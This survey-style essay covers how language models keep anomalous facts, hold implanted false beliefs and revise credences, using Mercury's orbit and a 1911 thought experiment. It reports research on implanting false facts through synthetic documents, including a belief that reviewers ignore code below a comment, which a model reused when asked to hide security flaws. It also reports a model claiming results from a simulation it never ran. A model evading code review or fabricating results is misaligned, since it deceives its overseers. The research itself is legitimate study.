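A detector that looks for rare cases would have nothing to flag in the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, because the equality has no exceptions. Newton's theory would have allowed the two masses to differ, but that fact does not appear in any measurement of them.

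## What language models keep of exceptions and majority views

A language model learns from theories and arguments as well as measurements, so one trained on the physics of 1911 could in principle work out what Newton's laws left open. But most of that text took Newton's theory for granted, and little of it dealt with facts that didn't fit. Whether the model can use those facts depends on what training does with them.

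### Expecting a sentence and believing it

Suppose a model trained on the texts of 1911 completes two sentences. One, from a school textbook, begins "Newton's law of gravitation is", and the model gives "exact" a probability of 0.9. The other, from an astronomical journal, begins "The motion of Mercury", and the model gives "departs from Newton's law" a probability of 0.9 too. Both numbers may be right as forecasts of what a textbook and a journal would print. But they could not be one coherent person's credences in the two claims, because the law isn't exact if Mercury departs from it, so the two credences could add up to at most 1.

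The probability of a text also depends on its wording. An astronomer could write the excess as "43 seconds", "43″" or "forty-three seconds", and the model might give these probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15. They add up to 0.95, so almost all of the uncertainty is about the wording rather than the figure. Someone who looked only at the first would take P(E) to be 0.5. By the formula that limits an old fact's support to a factor of 1 / P(E), they would wrongly conclude that the anomaly could double the model's credence in a new theory.

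Glymour's problem arises for a reasoner whose credences in theories already take the old fact into account. Training does not guarantee that a language model's answers do so. Training that makes a report of the 43 arcseconds more probable need not affect how the model answers when asked whether Newton's law is exact. If it doesn't, the anomaly can still serve as new evidence even though the model has learned the report, and a question that brings the fact and the theory together could change the answer. If training has already changed the answer, the old-evidence problem applies much as it does to people, and measuring how much the anomaly counts as evidence requires comparing the model with one trained without it.

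### Scattered errors and consistent ones

When texts contradict each other, training might still favour the true ones, perhaps because the truth is more consistent. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the data and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other.

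Researchers usually check whether a model gives the right answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer, but this can be misleading. A problem in the random version had 12 possible wrong answers on average. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data, without remembering which error it had seen, would give the right answer 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.04. The right answer would win every comparison by 12 to 1, although the model considered right and wrong equally likely overall. Krestnikov therefore calculated

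share = P(right answer) / (P(right answer) + total P of all possible wrong answers),

which is 50 percent for a model that copies frequencies.

| Parameters | Random errors: right answer beats the wrong one (%) | Random errors: share (%) | False rule: share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 49.3 |

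The last column includes only problems whose right and wrong solutions are equally long, because shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. The low shares of the smallest models probably don't reflect a preference for errors, since a model of that size trained on data with no errors gave the right answer a share of only 64 percent on similar problems. That model spread probability over strings absent from its training data.

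The largest of these models therefore favoured the truth modestly over random errors, and none favoured it over a consistent false rule. An exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, which did lose ground to the truth. Krestnikov had argued in an earlier version that models prefer whichever answers compress the data best, but withdrew the claim after finding that the supporting experiments had mostly measured how wrong answers split their probability. Whether a model can predict the error seems to matter more. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the right answer's share was about 55 percent when the errors were random and about 44 percent when a digit in the problem determined the error. Krestnikov could not tell whether these models had moved towards the false answers or had only become less confident of the right ones.

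Frequency mattered a great deal when the errors were consistent. A false rule that supplied 60 percent of the solutions won 72 percent of the comparisons, and one that supplied 80 percent won 90 percent. Random errors had a disproportionately small influence. When there were four for each correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one a share of 36 percent, compared with the 20 percent that copying frequencies would give.

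A scientific consensus resembles the consistent rule in the majority. Everyone who applied Newton's law to the same orbit got the same answer, and hardly anybody in 1911 was using another law. The explanations of Mercury's excess were more like the random errors, because astronomers disagreed, proposing a planet, a ring, dust or a different exponent in Newton's law. A model could easily give the figure of 43 a higher probability than any one of these explanations without having rated the explanations as bad.

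This filtering works in Krestnikov's problems because the right answers follow from rules that a model can learn, while the random errors do not. A true observation that no known rule predicts has the same disadvantage as an error, so the filtering is not a reliable way to find the truth.

### Implanting a false fact

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on the contradictory solutions. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied what happens when a model that has already learned the truth is trained on thousands of documents that contradict it. They first described a world in which a false claim is true. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, wrote many examples of each and revised them. The researchers then continued training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 of these documents.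 They did this for twelve claims, from invented news events to a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of the distance.

They loosely defined believing a fact as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts". By that standard, the models came to believe all but the most implausible claims. In the hardest test, they showed a model both the true and the false world and had it reason about which was more likely to be real. Scores for the false world fell steadily as the claims became less plausible.

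Haiku used the false inverse-cube law of gravity to solve a physics problem, but it recognized that the law was false when it saw both that law and the inverse-square law described. Similarly, when asked to compare the truth with the claim that human reviewers ignore any code below a certain comment, the model nearly always rejected the claim. But when instructed to hide security flaws in code, it sometimes added the comment anyway.

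In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly models hold such beliefs. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. For comparison, they tried stating the claim in the prompt and editing the model's parameters directly. Direct editing mostly failed. Prompting worked until somebody challenged the claim, but most beliefs implanted through documents survived such challenges. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false, and that it should answer from first principles, lowered its belief only slightly. Most beliefs also held up when a second model argued against them for four turns.

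Slocum and colleagues also had another model, Qwen3-32B, think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it answered. None of the methods they used to lengthen its reasoning consistently reduced its belief in the false claims, and it changed sides partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. In one answer it recalled the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F but still decided on the implanted 450 °F. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the training developers use to improve reasoning gives models no incentive to question what they firmly believe. Today's models are much stronger than the ones tested, but larger models in the same family believed the false claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

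### Noticing the conflict

Under an inverse-cube law, a planet that strayed slightly from a circular orbit would spiral into the Sun or away from it. Nearly everything Llama had learned about the solar system was therefore evidence against the implanted law. Yet Llama used the law in physics problems, as Haiku had, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. When Slocum and colleagues asked it to find what was wrong with a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. It had the knowledge to detect the conflict but used it only when asked to look for a mistake.

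Most of the other beliefs passed even this test. Except on the least plausible claims, models usually failed to find the falsehood in a text that agreed with their training documents. A model of 1911 might similarly fail to find the error in an essay on Newton's law, because its training data would contain far more arguments for the law than against it. But that data would also include Mercury, whereas Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the implanted claim.

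They could predict fairly well which claims the extra training would implant. Before that training, they gave the original model multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it assigned to the false answers. That probability explained about 60 percent of the variation in most of the later belief scores. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were less predictive. For an experimenter who wants something like a credence, answer probabilities therefore seem a better guide than the model's own ratings.

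Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the most implausible claims, although the model easily recognized the documents as untrustworthy when asked about them. Citing famous institutions, invented ones or none also made little difference. But when the researchers trained a model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that a claim was true, it did not believe the claim once they removed the instructions.

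An astronomer's remark that an observation was probably a mistake is also a kind of label. If training often separates a claim from its label, a model could learn of an anomaly without learning to dismiss it. It could equally come to believe in Vulcan from writers explaining that Vulcan does not exist. The experiments were extreme, though, because thousands of documents repeated one claim and only the label contradicted it. Belief usually appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and few anomalies receive that much attention.

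Slocum and colleagues also examined the models with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by a network's internal activity. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained new probes to separate the false ones from true statements, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. These probes caught most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones. This doesn't prove that the model represented the caught claims as false, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

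A learner that conditionalizes on a new fact also revises its credence in related claims but not unrelated ones. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a blog post, examines whether a model trained to believe that astronomers found a new planet in 2025 would also expect new astronomy textbooks in 2026. Of the two models tested, the smaller, with 3 billion parameters, consistently changed related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. The 8-billion-parameter model mostly left unrelated beliefs unchanged but did not always change related ones by much.

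### Combining facts from separate documents

An anomaly may also be spread over many documents, none of which states it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can combine such scattered information during training. In one experiment, the researchers invented names for five real cities and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each. They called Paris "City 50337", and the statements gave only its approximate distance and direction from known places at least 2,000 kilometres away. They then asked which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there. The model did consistently better than chance, although the questions included no distances and it could not write out any reasoning.

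GPT-3.5 also learned whether a coin was biased from individual tosses, and worked out some mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs. It did worse when up to 200 examples were in the prompt instead of the training data, though again it could not reason in writing. GPT-4 did better on the tasks that both models attempted. But *Connecting the Dots* describes the ability as unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the 19 functions in one task.

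Inferring Paris from a list of distances is a little like inferring Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the model only had to choose among places already in its training data. It was also trained on thousands of similar statements about the same unknown city. By contrast, the equations of a new theory and an old measurement that supports it may each appear in only a few documents, written by people in different fields with different vocabularies.

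Later work by Slocum and colleagues suggests that variety matters more than repetition. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions were used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about a claim roughly as well as the others, but were much worse at working out its consequences or applying it in tasks that never mentioned it. If a fact appears often but always in the same kind of passage, a model may therefore recite it easily but struggle to use it elsewhere.

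### Facts seen only once

Many possible anomalies appear in very few documents. Darwin had to collect his cases of ill-adapted animals one by one, and some were probably in only a book or two. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can make discoveries because of facts they have seen only once, which the paper calls monofacts.

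The argument begins with the Good-Turing estimate. If 2,000 of 10,000 randomly sampled statements appear only once, the chance that the next statement will be new is about 20 percent. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had used this estimate to show that some language models must generate falsehoods. A model is calibrated, roughly, if the probabilities it assigns to statements match how often they occur. In this example, a calibrated model must assign about 20 percent of its probability to statements that weren't in the sample, and Kalai and Vempala assumed that nearly all of those are false.

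Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries are also statements the model has never seen. They assume that some unseen statements lie on a frontier, where each has a probability between α and β of being true given the training data. The rest are almost all false. Let μ be the share of training statements that appear only once, and let ρ be the share of the model's probability for unseen statements that goes to those off the frontier. For a well-calibrated model and a large training set, the expected probability it gives to discoveries is then

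at least α(1 − ρ)μ and at most βμ.

If μ is 0.2, α is 0.1, β is 0.5 and ρ is 0.4, the model should produce discoveries between 1.2 and 10 percent of the time. The full theorems add terms for poor calibration and small samples, which widen the range. A model that explores the frontier must also produce falsehoods, one for each discovery if every statement there has an even chance of being true.

To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose a material's formula from its chemical elements, desired properties and a partial description of its crystal structure. The training materials came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. The researchers counted a training example as a monofact if no other example had the same set of elements. They made eleven kinds of training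 set, in which the share of monofacts ranged from zero to 100 percent, and gave each model 16 attempts per test material. The success rate of gpt-oss-20b rose from 21.3 percent with no monofacts to 22.5 percent when half the examples were monofacts and 27.8 percent when all were, so most of the gain came as the share rose above half.

The second task was to change a 200-base DNA sequence to give it a chosen level of activity in three kinds of human cell. Here a monofact was a sequence that overlapped with no other by more than 150 bases. Success again rose with the share of monofacts in both models. In the materials task it also rose when the researchers kept the number of different sets of elements constant, so greater variety did not fully explain the rise. The advantage disappeared when the model went through the second stage of training three or five times, which made it less calibrated.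 On test materials similar to the training data, more monofacts led to more discoveries and more false proposals, as the theory predicts.

These results show that a collection of data with many rare cases can help a model find new ones, but not that the model can use any particular rare fact. The successful answers were new examples of familiar kinds of chemistry and genetics, and none counted against an accepted theory. The theorems also assume that the training data contain no false statements, which is far from true of the texts of 1911. General relativity's predictions might not be on the frontier of a model trained on those texts, because the frontier contains only statements that the training data make reasonably probable.

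### Which anomalies stay usable

An anomaly has the best chance of remaining usable if writers report it consistently in several kinds of text and explain how to calculate what the accepted theory predicts. Mercury's excess precession met most of these conditions in 1911. A model would probably still use Newton's law for ordinary problems, as astronomers sensibly did, and might mention Mercury only when asked what was wrong with the law.

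A scattered anomaly is more likely to get lost. Training can easily treat conflicting reports, like those of unknown objects near the Sun in 1878, as random errors. This is harmless if the reports are mistaken, but early reports of a real effect may conflict just as much, and a model has no general way to tell the difference from the text alone. An observation that appears once, such as one of Darwin's, may leave some trace in the model, but the experiments with monofacts don't show that anyone could get the model to use it as evidence.

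A model trained on consensus data would easily retain the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, but as a law rather than as an anomaly. It might not mention the equality even if asked to find mistakes in Newton's theory, so someone would have to ask it which facts the theory assumes without explaining.

The hardest case is Newcomb's planetary tables, where the anomaly appears only as an added constant. A model could recognize the constant as a correction if its training data also included Newcomb's account of how he chose it. If it had only the tables, it would have to recalculate Mercury's motion from Newton's law and notice that the result was 43 arcseconds per century too low.

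## How language models respond to evidence against what they hold

Suppose a model trained on the astronomy of 1911 has done that calculation and found the missing 43 arcseconds. It still has to lower its credence in Newton's law, or in one of the assumptions behind the calculation, by a sensible amount. Several experiments in 2026 tested this kind of response, and their results seem to conflict. Some models update their credences almost perfectly when a problem supplies the probabilities. But models that run their own investigations often carry on as before after getting a result that counts against their hypothesis.

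### When the problem supplies the probabilities

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave language models problems from an invented science of proteins. Each problem had eight kinds of protein, whose hidden attributes followed known distributions, and six experiments that revealed something about those attributes. The prompt stated all the distributions, a starting probability for each protein and the results so far. The models had to work out the new probabilities.

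In a smaller example, four proteins start out equally probable, and an experiment measures one attribute as −1.47. The attribute follows a bell curve whose height at that value is 0.354 for a protein called Xylocorein and 0.012 for another called Nebulase. The measurement is practically impossible for the other two. It therefore favours Xylocorein over Nebulase by 29 to 1, giving Xylocorein a probability of 0.967. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gave exactly this answer when it could reason in writing first. When it had to answer at once, it gave Xylocorein 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357, as though the measurement favoured Xylocorein by only 1.8 to 1.

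All five open models in the study did badly without written reasoning. Three had a reasoning mode, and when they used it, they came close to the exact answers. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

In a harder version, no formula gives the probabilities, so one has to estimate them by simulation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation but had no way to run a program. It reported results from a simulation it had never run, and gave 0.85 to a protein whose true probability was 0.26. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned to a credence of exactly zero for two proteins whose true probabilities were 0.16 and 0.26, and no later evidence could have raised those credences. Once it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came within 0.015 of every probability.

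These credences are much less consistent across conversations than within one. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate conversations, the models' probabilities usually contradicted one another. Within a single conversation, Gemini's did so in 10 percent of cases and Gemma's in one case out of 30. A model could therefore calculate correctly that Mercury's orbit counts heavily against Newton's law, then call the law certain in its next conversation.

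### Results that agents collect and ignore

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a simulated laboratory. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific fields. In one task, an agent had to identify unknown metal ions by adding reagents to a simulated solution and watching what settled out. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model gpt-oss-120b.

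To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of runs. A step could state a hypothesis, test it, report evidence, judge the evidence, update a belief or commit to an answer. Claude also linked each step to the earlier ones it drew on. People labelled 25 of the same runs, and Claude's labels agreed with theirs about as often as their labels agreed with each other.

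In 68 percent of the runs, the agent obtained at least one result that it did not use. It revised a belief after a refutation in 26 percent of the runs, and in 71 percent it never revised a belief.

Those figures are shares of all the runs in the sample, including runs in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so 26 percent is not the chance that an agent responds to a refutation. Agents left results unused most often, in 82 percent of runs, in tasks that mostly require following a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. An agent may also have used a result without writing that it did. Still, agents left results unused in 60 percent of runs in the tasks that depended on testing hypotheses, and even the best agents scored below 60 percent on the hardest versions of two of those three tasks.

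In a later study, researchers knew the right answer and could calculate what every result meant. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 60 artificial organisms each. Every organism had 20 genes that raised or lower one another's activity, three outside signals and three measurable traits. It also had one hidden fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal stuck on. A model could run about 30 experiments on each organism, in which it raised, lowered or blocked genes and switched on signals. It had to name the fault before it could try to repair the organism.

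The agents were better at repairing the organisms than at identifying what was wrong with them. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored the healthy traits every time but identified only 55 percent of the faults. Changing a gene further down the network can compensate for a fault elsewhere, so an agent can restore the traits without finding the fault, much as Newcomb's constant corrected the planetary tables without explaining Mercury's motion.

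Gogleva and colleagues had built the networks, so they could simulate every possible fault and find the experiments that would distinguish each one from the true fault. Where such experiments existed, agents ran at least one in 91 percent of sessions, typically with another 16 experiments still to come. Yet they named the right fault in only 30 percent of those sessions, which is far better than guessing among some 40 possible faults but poor for agents that had such evidence.

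In one session, the agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fit the true fault better than a fault in G008, but the agent still blamed G008 after 14 more experiments. None of the three results was decisive by the researchers' criterion. The agent ran a decisive experiment only after it had submitted its diagnosis.

To find out where the reasoning failed, the researchers gave all seven models the same evidence with varying amounts of help. The full records came from 43 past investigations, one per organism, nearly all by Opus 4.6.

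| What the models received | Lowest and highest accuracy among the seven models |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults and what each fault predicts | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| A full record, two possible faults and what each fault predicts | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| A full record and two possible faults, without predictions | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| A full record only | 0.37 to 0.77 |
| Nothing: the model ran its own experiments | 0.09 to 0.58 |

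The models could find the decisive result in a long record and draw the right conclusion from it if they were told what each fault predicted. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, the weakest did no better than chance at choosing between the two faults.

This makes the 91 percent less damning. Even if a result would be decisive for someone who knows the network, an agent that cannot tell what either fault predicts should treat it as about equally probable under both, and so leave its credences where they were. Like Einstein before November 1915, the agents may have lacked the derivation that turns a known fact into evidence. They also had little room to look for it in the replays, where each answer, including any reasoning, was limited to 1,024 tokens.

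The models had a different problem with uninformative results. When two faults predicted nearly the same reading, the right answer was that the result could not distinguish between them. Even when given the predictions, the models gave this answer only 30 to 53 percent of the time. Otherwise, they usually chose whichever prediction was slightly closer to the result.

### Keeping an answer and dropping it

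Models may resist evidence against what they have already said. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested for confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for a belief more readily than evidence against it. Their problems used made-up words, so the models could not rely on what they had learned. A problem might state that things of a certain kind normally have some property, and later add that a particular one is an exception. After each new fact, the model had to say whether a conclusion about that thing still held.

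For cases where the model had been answering yes, the researchers took its accuracy when the new fact supported the conclusion and subtracted its accuracy when the new fact defeated it. They tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, on two types of problem. The difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 comparisons they could make, although in one of the 17 it was less than a percentage point. GPT-5.1 had the largest difference, and on one type of problem it was right only 3.5 percent of the time when it should have stopped answering yes.

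A model that always repeated its last answer would score 100 percent on supporting facts and zero on defeating ones, so the measure can't distinguish a model that weighs evidence unfairly from one that hardly weighs it. Sadhu and colleagues also asked whether each fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion, which helps separate the two cases. GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 70B often labeled defeating facts correctly without changing the answer that depended on them. GPT-5-mini labeled these facts as weakening the conclusion 95 percent of the time but gave the correct new answer only 20 percent of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85 and 15 percent.

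Even the labels depended on the order of the questions. When the researchers asked about the effect of the fact first and the conclusion second, the share of correct labels for defeating facts fell sharply in four of the five models they retested, including a drop from 97 to 26 percent for Gemma 4 31B. Answering the question about the conclusion first had apparently helped the models choose the correct label.

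Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found the opposite mistake. In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C have scores of 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. A second message then withdraws B's priority, but the answer is still B because B also has the highest score.

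The researchers tested ten open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and all of them got the first question right. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7 percent when it should stay the same. Brief written reasoning raised the second figure to 74.5 percent. Wrongly changing the answer would matter for a scientific consensus, which usually has more than one source of support. When astronomers failed to find Vulcan, they lost one way to explain Mercury's motion under Newton's law, but the law had still correctly predicted Neptune's position.

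Models keep their answers too long in one experiment and drop them too easily in the other. The wording may explain some of this, because a message that withdraws B's priority mentions B, and a model could treat the message as a reason to reject B. One would expect both errors from a model that responds to the latest message, or to its own last answer, without working out again what all the remaining facts imply.

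### Knowing that an update is due

The protein problems left a model very little to do except calculate. The prompt listed the hypotheses, gave the probability of each result under each one, included only relevant results and asked for new credences. In an investigation, an agent has to supply all of this itself, and it can fail even if it does the final calculation perfectly. Just listing the alternatives can be hard, as it was for the small models working with interval rules in the hypothesis-expansion experiment.

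Mercury's orbit illustrates the difference. A good reasoning model should easily update any prior odds when given the measured excess in the orbit's precession and the predictions of Newton's theory and general relativity. But a model trained on the texts of 1911 might come across the excess while answering a question about eclipses, where nothing suggests that Newton's law is in doubt. It would first have to recognize that the excess is evidence about Newton's law.

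Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of noticing in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They put agents in a simulated room with balls and boxes and asked them only to explore freely and report what they learned. In 14 versions of the room, one physical law differed from the real one, so that heavier objects might fall more slowly, for example. To count as a discovery, a report had to state the altered law correctly, including when it applied, and support it with experiments.

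Only one of the twelve models, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, discovered anything, and it did so in 16.7 percent of its runs. In one room, a hidden force drove a red ball north but paused whenever the agent pushed or threw something. Both GPT-6-Astra and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball start moving again by itself. GPT-6-Astra postponed its planned collision to investigate and found the rule, while Gemini went ahead with its planned tests and never followed up on the movement.

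Even when the researchers told GPT-6-Astra that the laws might be unusual and gave it a clue, it succeeded in only 28.6 percent of runs, so noticing was not the only obstacle. The percentages imply three runs per room, so successes rose from 7 in 42 runs to 12, which could be chance. Many of the failures were partial discoveries. In one room, the model established that certain red balls attracted each other, but not how the attraction changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls. Allowing 500 steps instead of 100 didn't help, because the model usually stopped after about 40.

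Encouraging models to see more anomalies also risks more unfounded claims. In a room with ordinary physics, 36 percent of the reports claimed that a physical law had been altered or gave an unsupported explanation. One DeepSeek model concluded that a grey tile was slippery because a ball travelled further on it, but didn't account for the ball already moving when it was pushed.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a similar test by ARIA, a British research funding agency. Agents explored five virtual worlds, each with about five rules that contradict ordinary science. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, so an agent can at least propose laws that conflict with what it has learned. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three of the five in physics, ecology or genetics. But the test is weak evidence about whether agents give up familiar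 laws, because ARIA counted only the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong rules. An agent could have submitted both a familiar law and its replacement.

In DiscoverPhysics, the other test with invented laws, Wiemann and colleagues warned the models at the start that physics might be different. The warning removes much of the need for models to notice the difference themselves. Newer models have improved quickly on this test. GPT-5.5 succeeded on a single attempt 22 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for GPT-5.4.

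### Task, prompt or training

Agents may revise their beliefs more often than their written records show, because nobody asked them to record the revisions. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) tested something close to this in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, where they had GPT-5.5 investigate which crystal structures a simulation program favours and why. When GPT-5.5 worked as an ordinary planning agent, 83 percent of its classified steps were tests and none was an explicit belief update.

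They then gave the same model a protocol for tracking hypotheses. The model had to assign each hypothesis a credence, could change that credence only by attaching evidence, and could call a hypothesis refuted only once its credence had fallen to 0.2 or lower. With this protocol, the model updated its beliefs after 78 percent of the steps that recorded evidence. Its credence in one plausible hypothesis about electrons fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and its credence in a refinement of that hypothesis later fell from 0.58 to 0.18.

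Updates are therefore missing from written records partly because of how researchers set up the task. The change is less impressive than it sounds, because the protocol prompts the agent for a new credence whenever it attaches evidence. The researchers also ran each kind of agent only three times and did not check whether the conclusions became more accurate. In the three research tasks they examined most closely, every hypothesis that started with a credence above 0.7, where a consensus theory would normally start, ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have chosen its high credences well, or may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough.

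Task design explains much less of the agents' failure with the faulty organisms. They were instructed to find the cause and had to commit to an answer, and they still got it wrong most of the time.

Better instructions don't seem to be enough either. Park and colleagues told models to review the remaining evidence before answering, which raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stay the same. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the first steps of a successful run, which helped with procedural tasks. But in tasks such as identifying ions, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

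Letting a model reason at length can make a much larger difference. In the confirmation-bias test, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on one type of problem was 67 percentage points lower for defeating facts than for supporting ones. Extended reasoning reduced the gap to one point. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before answering, had a 67-point gap on the same problems.

Reasoning may also help less with beliefs that come from training, as the experiments with implanted beliefs suggested. The made-up facts in these problems were a few lines earlier in the conversation, so a model could reread them and work out the answer again. It can't reread the many training texts that made it confident in Newton's law.

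Developers could train models to revise their beliefs better, and Ríos-García and colleagues argue that they should train the reasoning itself. Park and colleagues tried a simple version, training five models on the correct answers to each of their four tasks, with at most a thousand examples per task. Accuracy in cases where the answer should stay the same rose by 32 to 53 points, depending on the task. But models trained only on the task with three candidates improved by 2 to 6 points on the others. Lack of practice clearly explains some of the errors, but the models seem to have learned mainly how to do each task.

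Stronger models do better overall, but not at every step. When each model investigated the 43 organisms itself, Opus 4.6 identified 58 percent of the faults and GPT-4o identified 9 percent. When both read the same records and had to choose between two faults, GPT-4o scored 74 percent and Opus 65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of Opus's advantage therefore came from collecting better evidence. In the confirmation-bias test, GPT-5.1 did far worse than Gemma 4 12B, a small open model whose gap was 8 points on the same type of problem.

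The experiment with the faulty organisms suggests a more specific remedy than telling a model to keep an open mind. One could ask the model to derive what each theory predicts for Mercury's motion before asking how much that motion should lower its confidence in Newton's law. The models in the experiment were nearly always right once they had the predictions, although the researchers had supplied those predictions.

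## Models trained only on text from before a discovery

Today's language models were trained on many texts that use general relativity to explain Mercury's orbit, so their answers cannot show how a learner in 1911 would have treated the unexplained 43 arcseconds. Several groups have therefore built historical models, also called vintage models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen date. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare the problem of hindsight in modern models to one historians have always had. A historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war that followed, and no prompt can make a modern language model forget it.

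### The 1911 test

Hassabis described his test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. A system trained only on the knowledge of 1911 has to derive general relativity. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

Text published through 1911 already contains a good part of the reasoning that led to general relativity. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, argued in 1907 that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, and calculated in 1911 that the Sun should bend starlight. A model trained on everything published by the end of that year would start with roughly the knowledge Einstein had then. But he wrote those papers in German, so a model trained only on English would know them mostly through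 other people's accounts.

A more detailed proposal from May 2026, called the Einstein Test, describes how such an examination could work. Developers first submit their system, and only then does a committee of experts choose a historical breakthrough. The committee compiles what people knew before the breakthrough for the system to learn from, and explains which problems scientists were trying to solve at the time. The system can request experimental results, which the experts supply if the equipment of the period could have produced them. To pass, the system must produce a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

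The experts' opening explanation could easily spoil the test. If they mention a fact only because it later turned out to matter, they have already done part of the discovery. For general relativity, telling the system to think about why inertial and gravitational mass are equal would be a large hint, since most physicists before Einstein saw nothing there to explain. The proposal recognizes this danger, but someone still has to decide what counts as a fair description of the period's problems.

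Both tests require the system to produce a new theory, so a system could fail them and still be good at recognizing evidence. An easier experiment would be to give a model trained only on text up to 1911 Einstein's formula for perihelion precession and ask how much Mercury's orbit should lower the probability of Newton's law. Jefferys and Berger calculated that the orbit shifts the odds towards relativity by a factor of about 29, which could serve as a rough target.

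### Machina Mirabilis

In April 2026 Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, published a project called Machina Mirabilis that comes closer to the question of anomalies. His 3.3-billion-parameter model, GPT-1900, was first trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla then gave it four problems from the physics that led to quantum theory and relativity. In each prompt, he listed some observations and some assumptions of classical physics, and asked which assumptions had to be wrong. A modern language model judged the answers.

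After the model's first stage of training, Hla trained it further before giving it these problems. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, one of the model descriptions he published under the username mhla, describes training it on physics texts and then on 32,489 short conversations, from which he had removed political opinions and similar content. He then used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training problems presented evidence such as radioactive decay, and mhla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* says the model had to reason through why nineteenth-century physics could not explain it.

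The model mostly failed, as Zhang reported in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper that draws on a feature in *Nature*. It could produce plausible physical language, but usually seemed to be imitating its sources without understanding how the observations were related. Its most striking answer concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This looks close, but not identical, to Einstein's 1905 explanation that light delivers its energy in separate packets.

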